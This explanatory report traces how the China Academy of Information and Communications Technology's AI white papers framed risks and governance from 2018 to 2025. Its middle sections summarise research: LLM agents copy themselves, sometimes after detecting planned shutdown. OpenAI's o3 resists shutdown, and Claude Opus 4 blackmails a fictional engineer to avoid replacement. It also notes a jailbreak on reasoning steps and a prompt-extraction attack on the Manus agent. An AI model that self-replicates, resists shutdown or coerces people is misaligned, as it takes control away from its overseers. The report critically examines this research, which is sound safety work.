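# The AI White Papers of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Their Governance Recommendations

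## The institute, the reports and how they are made

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute in Beijing under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It advises the government, helps write technical standards, tests products and publishes a large volume of research, including general reports on artificial intelligence. These reports survey the technology, companies and policies at the time of publication. They also set out what developers and governments should do about the risks, though the length of this discussion varies widely between reports.

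CAICT has published at least three of these general reports. *人工智能发展白皮书 产业应用篇（2018 年）*, or *Artificial Intelligence Development White Paper: Industry Applications*, came out in December 2018. *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* followed in April 2022, and *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025 年）*, or *Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Research Report (2025)*, in January 2026. They are referred to below as the 2018 edition, the 2022 edition and the 2025 report.

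### A ministry's research institute

CAICT is older than its parent ministry, MIIT. According to a member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group, it began in 1957 as the academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. As the government reorganised its telecoms ministry, the institute became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and passed to MIIT in 2008. In a document on file at the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), the Chinese government describes it as a think tank "directly under" MIIT that does policy research, standards work, testing and consulting for industry.

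CAICT's advisory work includes helping to draft policy. Its services brochure, *产品服务导册* (2021), counts 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013 for which the institute led the supporting work on the draft. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued nine of the national-level documents, and the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued the other eight. These numbers place CAICT close to the writing of policy, but they are its own promotional figures. They also don't show how many of the documents concerned AI, because the institute's field includes industrial networks, cheaper broadband and nuisance calls.

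It is just as close to the enforcement of technical rules. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile from a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, lists the institute's experts among the contributors to the Cybersecurity Law and the members of working groups in TC260, the national committee for information security standards. CAICT is also one of the outside technical bodies that help review network products under that law. It was a key certifier of equipment in the government's 5G trials.

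This overlap means that CAICT can have an interest in the advice its AI reports give. The 2018 edition, for example, recommends that government and industry build platforms for testing AI safety, a kind of work that CAICT does itself and offers to companies and local governments in its brochure. The advice may still be perfectly sound.

### What CAICT means by a white paper

CAICT's white papers are non-binding research publications. China's State Council also publishes white papers, but those are formal statements of government policy, as white papers are in many countries. CSET (2023), a centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese technology documents, classifies the 2022 edition as a think tank research report and treats such reports as a guide to the views of Chinese experts.

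The publications themselves support this. Each carries an ordinary copyright notice under which anyone who quotes it should credit the publisher. In the preface to the 2025 report, CAICT apologises for shortcomings, which it attributes to lack of time and the limits of the writing team's knowledge. A ministry would not open a regulation with such an apology. The 2018 edition contains a word processor's error message, "reference source not found", where a figure number should be.

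It is less clear how far the reports represent the ministry's views. DigiChina wrote in 2018 that CAICT's white papers show how both the institute and MIIT see a technology, and that MIIT was using them to claim a role while rival bodies within the party-state were setting standards and strategy. The *Original Source* profile from CSIS, a research centre in Washington, puts "think tank" in quotation marks, which seems fair for a body directly under a ministry. A reasonable working assumption is that a recommendation in one of these reports is acceptable inside MIIT, but only the ministry's own documents can show whether MIIT has adopted it.

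### The plans behind the reports

The 2018 edition draws on two such documents. One is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued on 20 July 2017 and which is available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) quotes the plan's best-known target, which is to make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

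MIIT then wrote a shorter-term plan for its own sector. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the text of this Three-Year Action Plan, dated December 2017 and covering 2018 to 2020. The plan has four tasks: developing smart products, strengthening the foundations (sensors, chips, open-source platforms), bringing AI into manufacturing, and building a support system of training data, standards, testing and security. Some targets are exact. By 2020, for instance, face recognition in complex moving scenes was to detect more than 97 percent of faces and identify more than 90 percent correctly. The target for testing is less specific, an "initial framework" for standards, evaluation and security assurance.

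The 2018 edition follows the action plan closely. It discusses all eight product families that MIIT singled out: connected vehicles, service robots, drones, medical imaging, video recognition, voice systems, translation and smart homes. MIIT wanted a high-quality base of annotated data and standard test data sets by 2020. A year later, CAICT recommended a high-quality library of training resources and standard test data sets, a goal the ministry had already adopted. The idea may still have started at CAICT. The institute's record of drafting makes that plausible, but nothing confirms it.

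### The editions and their chapters

| Edition | Published | Publisher | Main divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 edition | December 2018 | CAICT with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China | Overview of the industry; map of applications; present state and trends; recommendations |
| 2022 edition | April 2022 | CAICT | Policy; technology and applications; governance; outlook |
| 2025 report | January 2026 | CAICT | Technology and industry; applications; supporting ecosystem; safety governance; international cooperation; outlook |

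The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body, co-published the 2018 edition. The back page of that edition lists the same street address for CAICT and AIIA, 52 Huayuan North Road in Beijing's Haidian district. AIIA's role as co-publisher therefore adds little independent check.

General editions for 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024 are unconfirmed, though CAICT may have published them. It did publish specialist papers in some of those years. CAICT's *手机人工智能技术与应用白皮书（2019 年）* (2019), also produced with AIIA, covers AI in mobile phones, and CSET lists a July 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI that CAICT wrote with a research arm of the e-commerce company JD. The 2022 edition is the only general AI survey by CAICT on CSET's list, which runs to November 2023. But the list includes only documents that CSET had translated, so others may exist.

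Titles are also a poor guide. CAICT's *2018 世界人工智能产业发展蓝皮书* (2018), another broad survey, covers the world AI industry but is called a "blue book", and it includes research from the consultancy Gartner alongside the institute's own text. The December 2018 white paper is presented as the volume on industry applications, which implies at least one other volume. A volume on technical architecture would be the natural companion, but its existence is unconfirmed. No general edition later than January 2026 has been confirmed either. If CAICT keeps to the same calendar, a report on 2026 would be due in January 2027.

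The 2025 report probably continues the white papers, although CAICT mentions no predecessor in the preface. It has the same publisher and scope, and a serial number of the same form (No. 202516, against No. 202205 for the 2022 edition). On CAICT's website, both reports are in a folder named "bps", which matches the initials of *baipishu*, the Chinese for "white paper". CAICT also uses the new label, "research report", for its survey of the digital economy, *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025 年）* (2026), which is in the same folder. The change of name therefore looks more like house style than a change in the AI report's purpose, though CAICT has not explained it in either preface.

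The contents changed much more than the label. In the 2018 edition, the third chapter, on the state of products and applications, runs from page 5 to page 43 of a 47-page text and covers chips, speech recognition, fingerprint readers, drones, smart speakers and much else. The edition ends with less than three pages of advice, divided into five recommendations with a heading each: improve data resources, take safety risks seriously, build innovation platforms, explore several technical routes, and prepare for changes in employment.

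By 2022, the white paper had a full chapter on governance. In the preface to that year's edition, CAICT describes the next stage of AI in terms of innovation, engineering, and "trustworthiness and safety". It expects work on trustworthiness and safety to focus on applying abstract principles throughout an AI system's life cycle. The edition closes with an outlook.

The 2025 report has two chapters on governance, where the 2022 edition had one. The chapter on safety governance starts on page 51 and runs for about nine pages, which CAICT divides into risks, rules and practice. The chapter on international cooperation takes up another six. Technology and industry still come first and fill 26 pages. CAICT makes its recommendations within the discussion of each subject, not in a closing chapter. For example, it calls for better data collection in a passage on robots.

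Governance went from a short recommendation in the 2018 general report to a main subject from 2022 on. Some of this change may have come from moving governance out of separate papers and into the general survey, rather than from new interest in the subject. The 2018 edition was about applications, according to its subtitle, and CAICT was already writing about the risks elsewhere. In October 2018, two months before that edition appeared, DigiChina mentioned a CAICT white paper on AI safety and ethics.

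### Where the figures come from

CAICT builds the reports from its own measurements and other organizations' market research. In the 2018 edition, CAICT put China's AI market in 2017 at 23.74 billion yuan, up 67 percent from the year before, and the footnote lists only CAICT as the source. CAICT also monitored mobile apps and counted 95 that could mark homework automatically by April 2018. Much of the other data came from consultancies, sometimes indirectly. For example, CAICT cited its own blue book for a MarketsandMarkets forecast that the world computer vision market would grow from 2.37 billion dollars in 2017 to 25.32 billion in 2023.

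The 2025 report takes much more of its evidence from the institute's own testing than earlier reports did. CAICT uses its "Fangsheng" benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models, to conclude that the overall ability of leading language models rose 30 percent between the end of 2024 and December 2025. It also tracked eleven Chinese platforms that offer DeepSeek-R1 and found that the average share of successful requests rose from 87.01 percent in February 2025 to 99.36 percent in September. The report's discussion of data quality draws on CAICT's assessments of several large state-owned companies.

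CAICT could produce this useful first-hand measurement because it has a laboratory, but it also designs the test, runs it and interprets the result in its own survey. Outsiders can check some of the numbers more easily than others. The forecast that the power of the world's largest computing clusters will grow about 4.2 times a year comes with a 90 percent confidence interval, from 3.1 to 5.3. The size of China's "core AI industry", over 900 billion yuan in 2024 and an expected 1.2 trillion in 2025, is given only as a CAICT estimate. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) had already reported the 2025 figure from an industry forum in Beijing a month before the report came out. Comparing these estimates with the 2017 figure of 23.74 billion would not give a reliable growth rate, because a "market" and a "core industry" may not cover the same things.

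### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection against attack, theft or disorder). A writer in English has to choose between them. In the 2018 edition, CAICT uses *anquan* for the danger of a robot hurting people on a factory floor and, on the next page, for risks to data, algorithms and platforms. The edition also has a section on public *anquan*, about police cameras, counter-terrorism and disaster relief, where AI is the means of protection rather than the hazard.

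Translators have to decide case by case whether to render *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both. CSET uses "safety" in its summary of the 2022 edition. For a 2019 paper on AI standards by another MIIT institute, it uses "security" in the title but describes the contents as covering "security and safety". The title of the 2025 report's fourth chapter, *anquan zhili*, could be translated as "safety governance" or "security governance", and the chapter's contents justify either. A call for *anquan* evaluation may mean checking that a robot does not injure its owner, checking that nobody can steal the data it collects, or both. The number of times the word appears in each edition is therefore a poor measure of CAICT's interest in what English speakers call AI safety.

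## Which risks the reports name

CAICT's explanation of why AI is dangerous has almost reversed since 2018. In that year's edition, it blamed accidents on systems too weak for the settings in which people used them. In the 2025 report, it also warns of models that copy themselves, resist shutdown and threaten people, all of which require considerable ability. The 2022 edition dealt mostly with AI's effects on law and society.

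### AI that is too weak

In 2018, CAICT argued that AI's risks are uncertain because AI learns, adapts and acts for itself, whereas designers specify every function of an ordinary industrial product in advance.

Self-driving cars cannot handle every situation and tend to have accidents in unusual weather or road conditions. In 2015 a robot caused casualties at a Volkswagen factory, and in 2016 a Chinese service robot called Xiaopang ("Little Fatty") went out of control and injured someone. CAICT expected future robots for housework and nursing care to pose the same danger. It concluded that the risk came from AI too weak to deal with complex applications, not, as some people feared, from AI so strong that it threatened human survival.

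The cars fit this argument well, but the two robots are weaker evidence. CAICT gives no source for either accident and does not explain what went wrong. An industrial robot that repeats a fixed movement can crush a worker even if it contains no AI, and a service robot can hit someone because its operator made a mistake. In such cases, a safety fence or better controls might help more than making the robot more intelligent.

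Elsewhere, the same edition has a better example of a system failing in a crowded, changeable setting. Citing the *Independent*, CAICT reports that face recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police produced 104 alerts, of which two were correct, though CAICT used the figure to show that countries were making uneven progress with AI in policing.

CAICT based this argument on a low opinion of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies most modern AI. It compared a trained network to a conditioned reflex, saying that the network could learn one kind of task from many examples but had none of a person's flexibility or logic and could not reason from one case to another. On this view, more capable AI would be safer, and CAICT's advice to suppliers included improving their technology.

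CAICT saw no sign of "strong AI", meaning a machine with general intelligence like a human's. It wrote that the self-aware machines seen in films would not appear in the foreseeable future, and that fully driverless cars might not appear for a long time. But it also conceded that theory could neither prove nor refute that strong AI is possible, because people do not understand how their own intelligence arises. This concession weakens its dismissal of the survival risk. If nobody can rule strong AI out, its absence in 2018 suggests no danger soon, but later danger remains possible. CAICT also wanted researchers to look for routes to strong AI, for example through brain science. It treated strong AI as a distant goal and did not discuss what might go wrong if researchers achieved it.

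### What AI does to law and society

The Chinese text of CAICT's 2022 white paper, *人工智能白皮书（2022年）*, traces AI's risks partly to weakness but largely to the way its use disrupts existing rules, ethics and social order. It sorts the risks into three groups.

One group consists of technical flaws in deep learning. Models are fragile and open to attack. They are also too complex for people to follow their reasoning, and they depend so heavily on training data that prejudice in the data leads to unfair decisions. CAICT gives an example in an earlier chapter, where an attacker tampers with a stop sign and a self-driving system reads it as a speed limit. This resembles the 2018 argument, in which a car also fails in a setting it cannot handle, but here an attacker causes the failure. CAICT also names weaknesses in the operating systems, software libraries and hardware on which the models run.

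Another group of risks concerns the strain AI puts on existing law, which CAICT divides into legal status, privacy and liability. For legal status, it cites Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot named Sophia. For privacy, it cites a Chinese state television report that exposed many companies for improperly collecting customers' face data for commercial use. For liability, it mentions a patient's death in 2015 after robotic surgery in Britain.

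That last case shows how much CAICT's view of face recognition had changed. In 2018, CAICT described the technology mainly as a growing business and a useful tool for the police, and reported more than 50 correct identifications in Tiananmen Square during the 2017 National Day holiday. By 2022 it also saw face recognition as a source of harm, but the offenders in its example are companies. It mentions limits on government use only when describing foreign rules, such as bans by American states and cities.

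The remaining group is harm to ethics and social order, including discrimination, the replacement of workers and direct or indirect injury to people. CAICT gives the example of Xsolla, a Russian online payments company. In August 2021, Xsolla used an algorithm to judge which employees were unengaged and inefficient, and dismissed 147 of them, a third of its staff.

The "too weak" argument does not cover cases like this. Xsolla's algorithm did not have to malfunction for people to lose their jobs, and more accurate cameras would have made the companies' collection of face data more intrusive. CAICT's most extreme example, which it attributes to media reports, is the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 with an AI-controlled weapon, which worked as its owners intended if those media reports are right.

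CAICT had also become more hopeful about general AI, but it did not yet connect it with danger. In the technology chapter, CAICT describes very large models that learn from text, images and speech together as a useful step towards general AI. It reports that such models and their training data were growing 300-fold a year. None of the risks it lists is specific to these models. The edition appeared about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

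### Present risks in the 2025 report

In the 2025 report, CAICT divides risks by their cause. "Present risks" grow as more people and companies use AI, while "frontier risks" come from the increasing abilities of the most advanced models. The report gives three examples of each.

The first present risk concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. CAICT cites a February 2025 Duke University study in which an attack on these steps cut a model's refusal rate for harmful requests to 4 percent. CAICT does not name the model, although the study's title lists several, or give its refusal rate without the attack. The figure therefore shows that the defence could fail badly, but not how much of the failure the attack caused.

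The second risk is false output. The report's example is a June 2023 case in which an American federal court fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars for submitting a brief, written by ChatGPT, that cited invented cases. This is an odd choice for a survey of 2025, since the case was two and a half years old when the report came out, but it shows a harm that occurred outside a laboratory, which none of the frontier examples do.

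The third example is an attack on an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. According to CAICT, an attack on the agent Manus in March 2025 exposed its internal instructions, tool configuration and working procedures.

The report repeats the 2018 argument in this half of the list and in its chapter on technology. In that chapter, CAICT writes that language models still reason poorly about complex problems and invent facts. It also warns that a robot's performance may drop sharply on tasks outside its training data, a concern raised earlier about driverless cars.

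### Models that copy themselves

The frontier examples come from experiments, so their meaning depends on how the researchers set them up. CAICT describes each example in a sentence or two and leaves out most of the experimental conditions.

The claim about self-replication draws on two studies from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which anyone can download. They connected each model to an agent scaffold, software that lets a model make plans, run commands on a computer and read the results. Then they told the system to replicate itself and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine. Neither refused the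 instruction in any trial. In one failed trial, a system switched off its own model while trying to fix a fault.

CAICT writes that these two models, "through reinforcement learning and other methods", showed an ability to generate copies of themselves in an open environment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, but Pan and colleagues report that they took published models and added a scaffold. They first used two computers on a local network, then repeated the trials on an isolated machine as a precaution. "Open environment" describes neither arrangement well.

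The figure of 11 models out of 32 comes from the larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave each model ten trials, with a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on its size. The models dated from May 2024 to January 2025. The original and the copy ran on a single server in separate containers, or closed-off software environments. The researchers supplied the login details for the second container but left out some of the necessary software so that the system would have to notice what was missing and install it.

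CAICT's number is correct, since eleven systems succeeded at least once, but their success rates varied widely. The two best systems succeeded in seven trials out of ten, and one built on a much smaller model, with about 14 billion parameters, succeeded in three. The main test did not measure whether a model could break into a computer or escape from a company's servers, because the researchers had given it access to the copy's destination.

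CAICT does not mention that the systems in these trials were following an instruction. Pan and colleagues also reported some cases without an instruction, in which a system working on another task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself. These cases give some support to CAICT's suggestion that models do this on their own initiative, but the count of 11 comes from the trials with instructions.

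CAICT also leaves out the finding that models with greater general ability, as measured by the public benchmark LiveBench, copied themselves more often. The correlation was 0.694, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Pan and colleagues saw successes only among models that scored above 39. Of the findings, this one counts most directly against CAICT's 2018 expectation that greater ability would make AI safer.

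### Models that resist shutdown or make threats

CAICT's evidence for resistance to shutdown is a July 2025 study by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. CAICT reports that several OpenAI models had a clear tendency to refuse, and that the model o3 did so in 7 tests out of 100. "Clear tendency" is a strong phrase for that rate. How worrying the refusals are also depends on the models' instructions, which CAICT does not give. Ignoring an explicit order to allow a shutdown is more serious than continuing to work because nobody specified which order took priority.

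In its last frontier example, CAICT writes that Claude Opus 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, used threats 84 percent of the time to make testers halt its shutdown. According to Anthropic's own description of the test, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model then often threatened to reveal the affair.

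The model threatened a fictional engineer, not one of the testers, as eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* makes clear. Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived" and noted that it gave the model no ethical options. The model resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of this scenario, but that figure cannot be used to estimate how often it would threaten people in ordinary use.

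CAICT understates the result in one respect. The 84 percent figure applies to a version in which the emails said the replacement shared the model's values and was more capable. According to the passage Willison quotes, blackmail was more frequent when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

These simplifications mostly make the models seem more independent than they were in the experiments. The findings still have value because a contrived test can show that a model is able to do something, which developers need to know before they give it real access to email or servers. The rates are less useful, and they apply to models from 2024 and 2025, which newer systems have since surpassed.

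### General AI as a practical concern

By the 2025 report, CAICT was writing about general AI as something the industry is moving toward. In the outlook, it expects that progress to involve several uncertain "singularities", a word it does not define. It describes world models, internal simulations that an AI system uses to predict the physical world, as one of the main routes to general AI, but says they are still at an early stage.

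In the same outlook, CAICT no longer dismisses people who worry about AI systems that are too powerful. It writes that AI safety is difficult in theory as well as in engineering, and that developers should hold a physical line of defence against loss of control, a warning that would have been out of place in 2018. It does not predict that AI will threaten human survival, and it gives no date for general AI.

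### New evidence and new policy

Some of this change clearly follows from new evidence. The experiments behind the frontier examples date from December 2024 to July 2025, so CAICT could not have cited them in 2022. The systems the researchers tested did not exist then either.

But policy was already moving in the same direction before the experiments with o3 and Claude Opus 4. In its specialist report on AI risk governance, published in December 2024, CAICT cites the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023 and which calls for safer and more controllable AI. CAICT also observes that people's understanding of AI risk was becoming more global, systematic and forward-looking. Three months earlier, the national standards committee for information security, TC260, had issued its own *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). According to Fudan University,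 version 2.0 overhauled the official classification of risks.

Both probably mattered. Official interest in future risks made the subject a natural one for a ministry's institute, and the experiments then gave the institute something concrete to report. The framework's direct influence is harder to establish, because CAICT does not name either version in the 2025 report's chapter on safety governance.

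Policy may also help explain why CAICT pays attention to present risks. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and society. CAICT opens its specialist safety report of January 2026 with that policy, and argues that the industry can only keep growing if safety is part of its development. A government that wants more people to use AI has to care more about problems such as invented court cases and agents that leak data.

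Neither explanation accounts for the risks that CAICT dropped. Biased decisions, opaque models, unclear liability and lost jobs all featured in the 2022 groups, but none is among the six examples in the 2025 report. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone had solved these problems. CAICT returns to some other harms later in the chapter, such as fraud with faked images and video. The six examples are probably a selection of what seemed new or pressing in 2025, not a full list of the risks CAICT recognises.

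## What the reports recommend

CAICT's recommendations have become more technical since 2018, and some now extend well beyond China. In 2018 it mostly called for better data and technology and more testing. In 2022 it proposed grading AI systems by risk, and its 2025 report added tests of a model's inner workings and a physical safeguard against loss of control. It has been much less specific about how safe a system must be before anyone may use it.

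### Five recommendations in 2018

CAICT started with data, because deep learning needs a great deal of it. Training data was expensive to collect and label, its legal ownership was unclear, and much of the older data was poor. CAICT recommended collecting more data through sensors, automating more of the labelling, and setting common data standards within fields such as medicine and transport. It also called for work on privacy legislation and rules for the flow of data so that organisations could share it. It did not say who should carry out these recommendations, although companies can automate their own labelling and only the state can pass a privacy law.

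On safety, CAICT advised companies that supply AI products to improve their technology, do more training with data and carry out safety evaluations. It recommended the first two measures because it believed at the time that AI caused accidents by being too weak.

The recommendation on shared platforms is for government and industry. Besides common test data, CAICT proposed a safety assessment system for robots, connected vehicles and smart devices. It would cover a product from design and deployment through upgrades and maintenance to disposal, and assessors would examine risks from the data, the algorithms and the platform. This is the best safety idea in the edition, because a check before sale cannot catch a fault that arrives with a later software update, or personal data that stays on a discarded device. But CAICT did not say what a product would have to do to pass, or who could stop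 the sale of one that failed.

The advice to explore several technical routes is implicitly for researchers, and covers improvements to deep learning, brain science, and brain-computer interfaces. CAICT wrote that "we" should prepare for the effects on jobs, without specifying who. It cited a 2013 Oxford study as saying that machines might replace more than 700 occupations, and it expected effects on medicine and education as well as low-skilled work. It recommended publicity and training to help companies change their methods and workers change jobs. It did not mention income support, and the governance chapters of the two later reports contain no comparable advice on employment.

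On safety, CAICT also wrote a separate *AI Security White Paper*, and DigiChina published translated excerpts from it in February 2019.

### Soft law, hard law and rules for each setting

By 2022, CAICT saw AI governance entering a stage in which soft law (principles and codes that are not legally binding) and hard law (statutes and regulations) work together. CAICT took this model from its 2020 white paper on AI governance, in which governments, industry bodies, companies and the public share the work. In its December 2024 paper on risk governance, CAICT justified the combination more fully, arguing that legislation is slow and tends to lag behind the technology, while industry standards and tools can respond sooner.

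China was already using both ethical principles and laws to govern AI. A national expert committee had issued principles for responsible AI in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. China had no single AI law, but CAICT considered that the country's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information together gave firm control over the elements developers use to build AI.

CAICT also favoured different rules for different settings, because AI's uses and effects vary so much between them. It singled out three settings. For self-driving cars, Germany had an ethics code and a draft law, and China had drafted rules on the data that cars collect. In medicine, regulators concentrated on approving devices, and China published draft guidelines in June 2021 for reviewing AI products before registration. For face recognition, the main concerns were privacy and data security, which China addressed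 through its personal information law and a judicial interpretation from the Supreme People's Court.

Nearly all of this describes what governments were doing. CAICT presents the trend approvingly, but it does not tell the Chinese government which law to pass next.

### The four-part safety framework

CAICT writes that AI systems important to national security, the economy and social stability urgently need a safety framework covering goals, capabilities, technology and management. Under this framework, a company first sets its safety goals, then builds the capabilities to meet them, and supports those capabilities with technical measures and good management.

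The 2022 edition covers this in a paragraph and a diagram, both from CAICT's *AI Safety Framework* of December 2020. CAICT wrote the framework under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau, together with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and with Baidu, Tencent and two security companies, some of which would use the framework themselves.

The 2020 paper sets six goals. Applications should be lawful, functions reliable and controllable, data secure and trustworthy, decisions fair, behaviour explainable, and incidents traceable. It also sets out capabilities in five levels, which CAICT adapted from a 2015 model of network security by Robert M. Lee, an analyst at the training organisation SANS. Each level depends on the ones below it, takes more effort to build than they do, and gives a smaller return on investment.

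The levels might apply to the 2022 edition's example of an altered stop sign as follows. "Architecture security" means designing the car well from the start, for example by training its vision model on altered signs and making the car hand control back to the driver in dangerous situations. "Passive defence" adds a separate detector for tampered images. "Active defence" has human experts monitor the system as it runs and respond to incidents. "Threat intelligence" means collecting information about new attacks. At the top level, "counterattack", the company traces the attacker and takes legal action.

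The technical measures protect the application itself, its algorithms, its training data and the software platform developers used to build it. Some are simple. Speech recognition companies, for instance, limit how often a customer can query their models, which makes the models harder to copy from their answers. For management, CAICT recommends a department responsible for AI safety, contacts in the business, research, legal and personnel departments, and a separate body that checks whether everyone follows the rules.

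In 2020 CAICT judged that existing techniques could support only the two lowest levels, but it left this caveat out of the 2022 edition. The framework mainly covers faults in AI systems and attacks on them, and CAICT left deliberate misuse to law and regulators. The framework would be of limited help to the staff Xsolla dismissed, because nobody had attacked the algorithm, although the goals of fair and explainable decisions would still apply.

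### Trustworthy AI as a bridge

CAICT describes trustworthy AI as a method for turning abstract governance principles into specific requirements for a company's research, management and operations. The idea comes from its July 2021 white paper on the subject. *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the online technology policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists security, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy among that paper's standards, and notes that it covers the roles of government, researchers and companies. The tracker classifies the paper as a design requirement adopted by central government, which overstates the authority of a non-binding publication.

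CAICT traces unfair AI decisions largely to training data that underrepresents some groups. It therefore recommends that developers assemble more complete and varied data, check the data periodically, and use algorithms that include a numerical measure of fairness. Engineers can carry out these tasks, and auditors can check them, more easily than an instruction to "be fair". But CAICT does not specify which measure to use or what score is acceptable.

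For privacy, the white paper recommends techniques that let organisations use one another's data without seeing the raw records. For explainability, it suggests, as one option, using a simpler model that people can follow to imitate a complex model's behaviour around a particular decision. CAICT admitted that such explanations were still at an early stage.

It also recognised that these aims can conflict. For example, deleting information about people's ethnicity may protect their privacy, but it makes discrimination harder to detect. CAICT wanted researchers to study the requirements together and to cover the whole system as well as the model. That is sensible advice, but whoever applies the method must still make the hardest decision, which aim should give way.

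### Nine cells without thresholds

In the 2022 edition, CAICT expressly presents one proposal as its own, a scheme for classifying AI systems by type and grading them by level of risk. The EU's draft AI Act, the American Algorithmic Accountability Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and Chinese guidelines on algorithms all call for some sorting of this kind. But according to CAICT, they either don't explain how to do it or define the grades by listing typical systems. A regulator then has no method for grading a new kind of system that isn't on the list. The criticism seems unfair to Canada, which assigns impact levels with a scored questionnaire.

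CAICT's alternative sorts systems into three types by how autonomous they are, and into three risk levels by how important they are and how much harm they could do. Each type can have any risk level, so the grid below has nine cells. CAICT gives no examples, so the two systems in the grid are this report's own illustrations.

| Type of system | Medium-low risk | High risk | Ultra-high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
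| Assists humans | | Software that marks possible tumours on scans for a radiologist | |
| Human-machine hybrid | | | |
| Fully autonomous | Robot vacuum cleaner | | |

Two scales are better than one because a scale of autonomy alone would rank the vacuum cleaner, which works without supervision, as a greater concern than the scanning software, which decides nothing by itself. The vacuum cleaner can do little damage, but the software could contribute to a death if it misses a tumour.

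But the scanning software could just as well go in the ultra-high column, because CAICT does not say how many people a system must affect, or how badly, before it moves up a level. Nor does it explain where assistance ends and a hybrid system begins, which matters if the radiologist accepts almost every suggestion. It attaches no duties to any cell and has no equivalent of the EU's category of unacceptable systems. CAICT therefore repeats the fault it found in other rules, and its scheme lacks the advantage of a list, which at least tells the makers of listed products how those products are classified.

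### A procedure for companies in 2024

The December 2024 specialist paper on risk governance adds some of what was missing from the grid. CAICT based it on the 2021 white paper and addressed it to companies that provide AI technology or applications. CAICT recommends that these companies identify, assess and respond to risks, with suitable staff and rules in place throughout.

To identify risks, a company examines its data, models, software and hardware, and then the harm its application might do to people and society. One team simulates attacks while another defends the system. To assess a risk, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm and compares the result with the level of risk it considers acceptable. A risk far above that level has high priority.

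A company's response to a risk depends on the risk's priority and cost. If a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and the company cannot reduce it soon, CAICT advises postponing or cancelling deployment. If a cheap measure would help, the company should take it. The company can insure against a risk that is expensive but does little harm to society, and accept a minor one while continuing to monitor it. It then checks whether the remaining risk is low enough to put the system into use.

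This is much more practical than the nine cells because it sets out what a company should do about a risk once it has found one. Its weakness is that the company largely decides for itself what is acceptable. CAICT expects the company to consider the law, industry standards and social ethics, but a company that wants to launch a product has a reason to be lenient.

### Looking inside models and keeping a physical safeguard

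In the 2025 report, CAICT recommends a more complete system for identifying risks and protecting against them. Identifying risks would require a risk framework with a sound theoretical basis, tools that can test text, images, sound and video, and tests that examine a model's internal workings.

The last of these, testing a model's internal workings, is the most ambitious. Most tests ask a model questions and mark its answers, which CAICT criticises elsewhere in the report as too much like an exam. A test of internal workings would also examine the calculations that produced the answers. This could help detect the deceptive behaviour described among the frontier risks, since a model that misleads its testers may still give acceptable answers. CAICT names no technique for doing this and does not say whether any is ready for routine use.

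Protection should be "dynamic", meaning that developers keep adjusting it as threats change. CAICT uses the same word in its specialist safety report of January 2026, explaining that new technology creates new weaknesses and new uses create new problems for governance. The idea resembles active defence, one of the levels for which CAICT thought in 2020 that the techniques were missing.

Finally, CAICT calls for a physical line of defence against loss of control, but only in a single clause and without an example. This could mean a switch that cuts the power to a server, or a mechanical limit on the force of a robot's arm. Such a safeguard is attractive after the experiments on shutdown because it works whether or not the model follows an instruction. It would be less effective against a model that had already copied itself to another computer.

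### Recognising products and sharing models across borders

The 2025 report also contains CAICT's first detailed proposals for other countries. CAICT suggests trials in which members of a trade or political group recognise one another's approval of AI products, so one certificate would be valid in several countries. The trials would start with RCEP, a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries, and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. CAICT also proposes a public service to explain each country's rules to companies in several languages, with special help for small firms.

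CAICT expects countries to agree fairly easily on technical interfaces and test methods, but to keep different standards for privacy and the ethics of algorithms for a long time. A shared certificate might therefore work for testing whether a delivery robot stops for pedestrians, but it is harder to imagine one covering when the police may use face recognition. CAICT does not say who would issue the certificates or who would be liable if a certified product hurt someone.

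For open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, CAICT proposes a shared governance platform and cooperation centres under BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security and economic group. Members would share computing power, data and algorithms, and developing countries would get easier access to good models. China would benefit too. By CAICT's count, people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times by December 2025.

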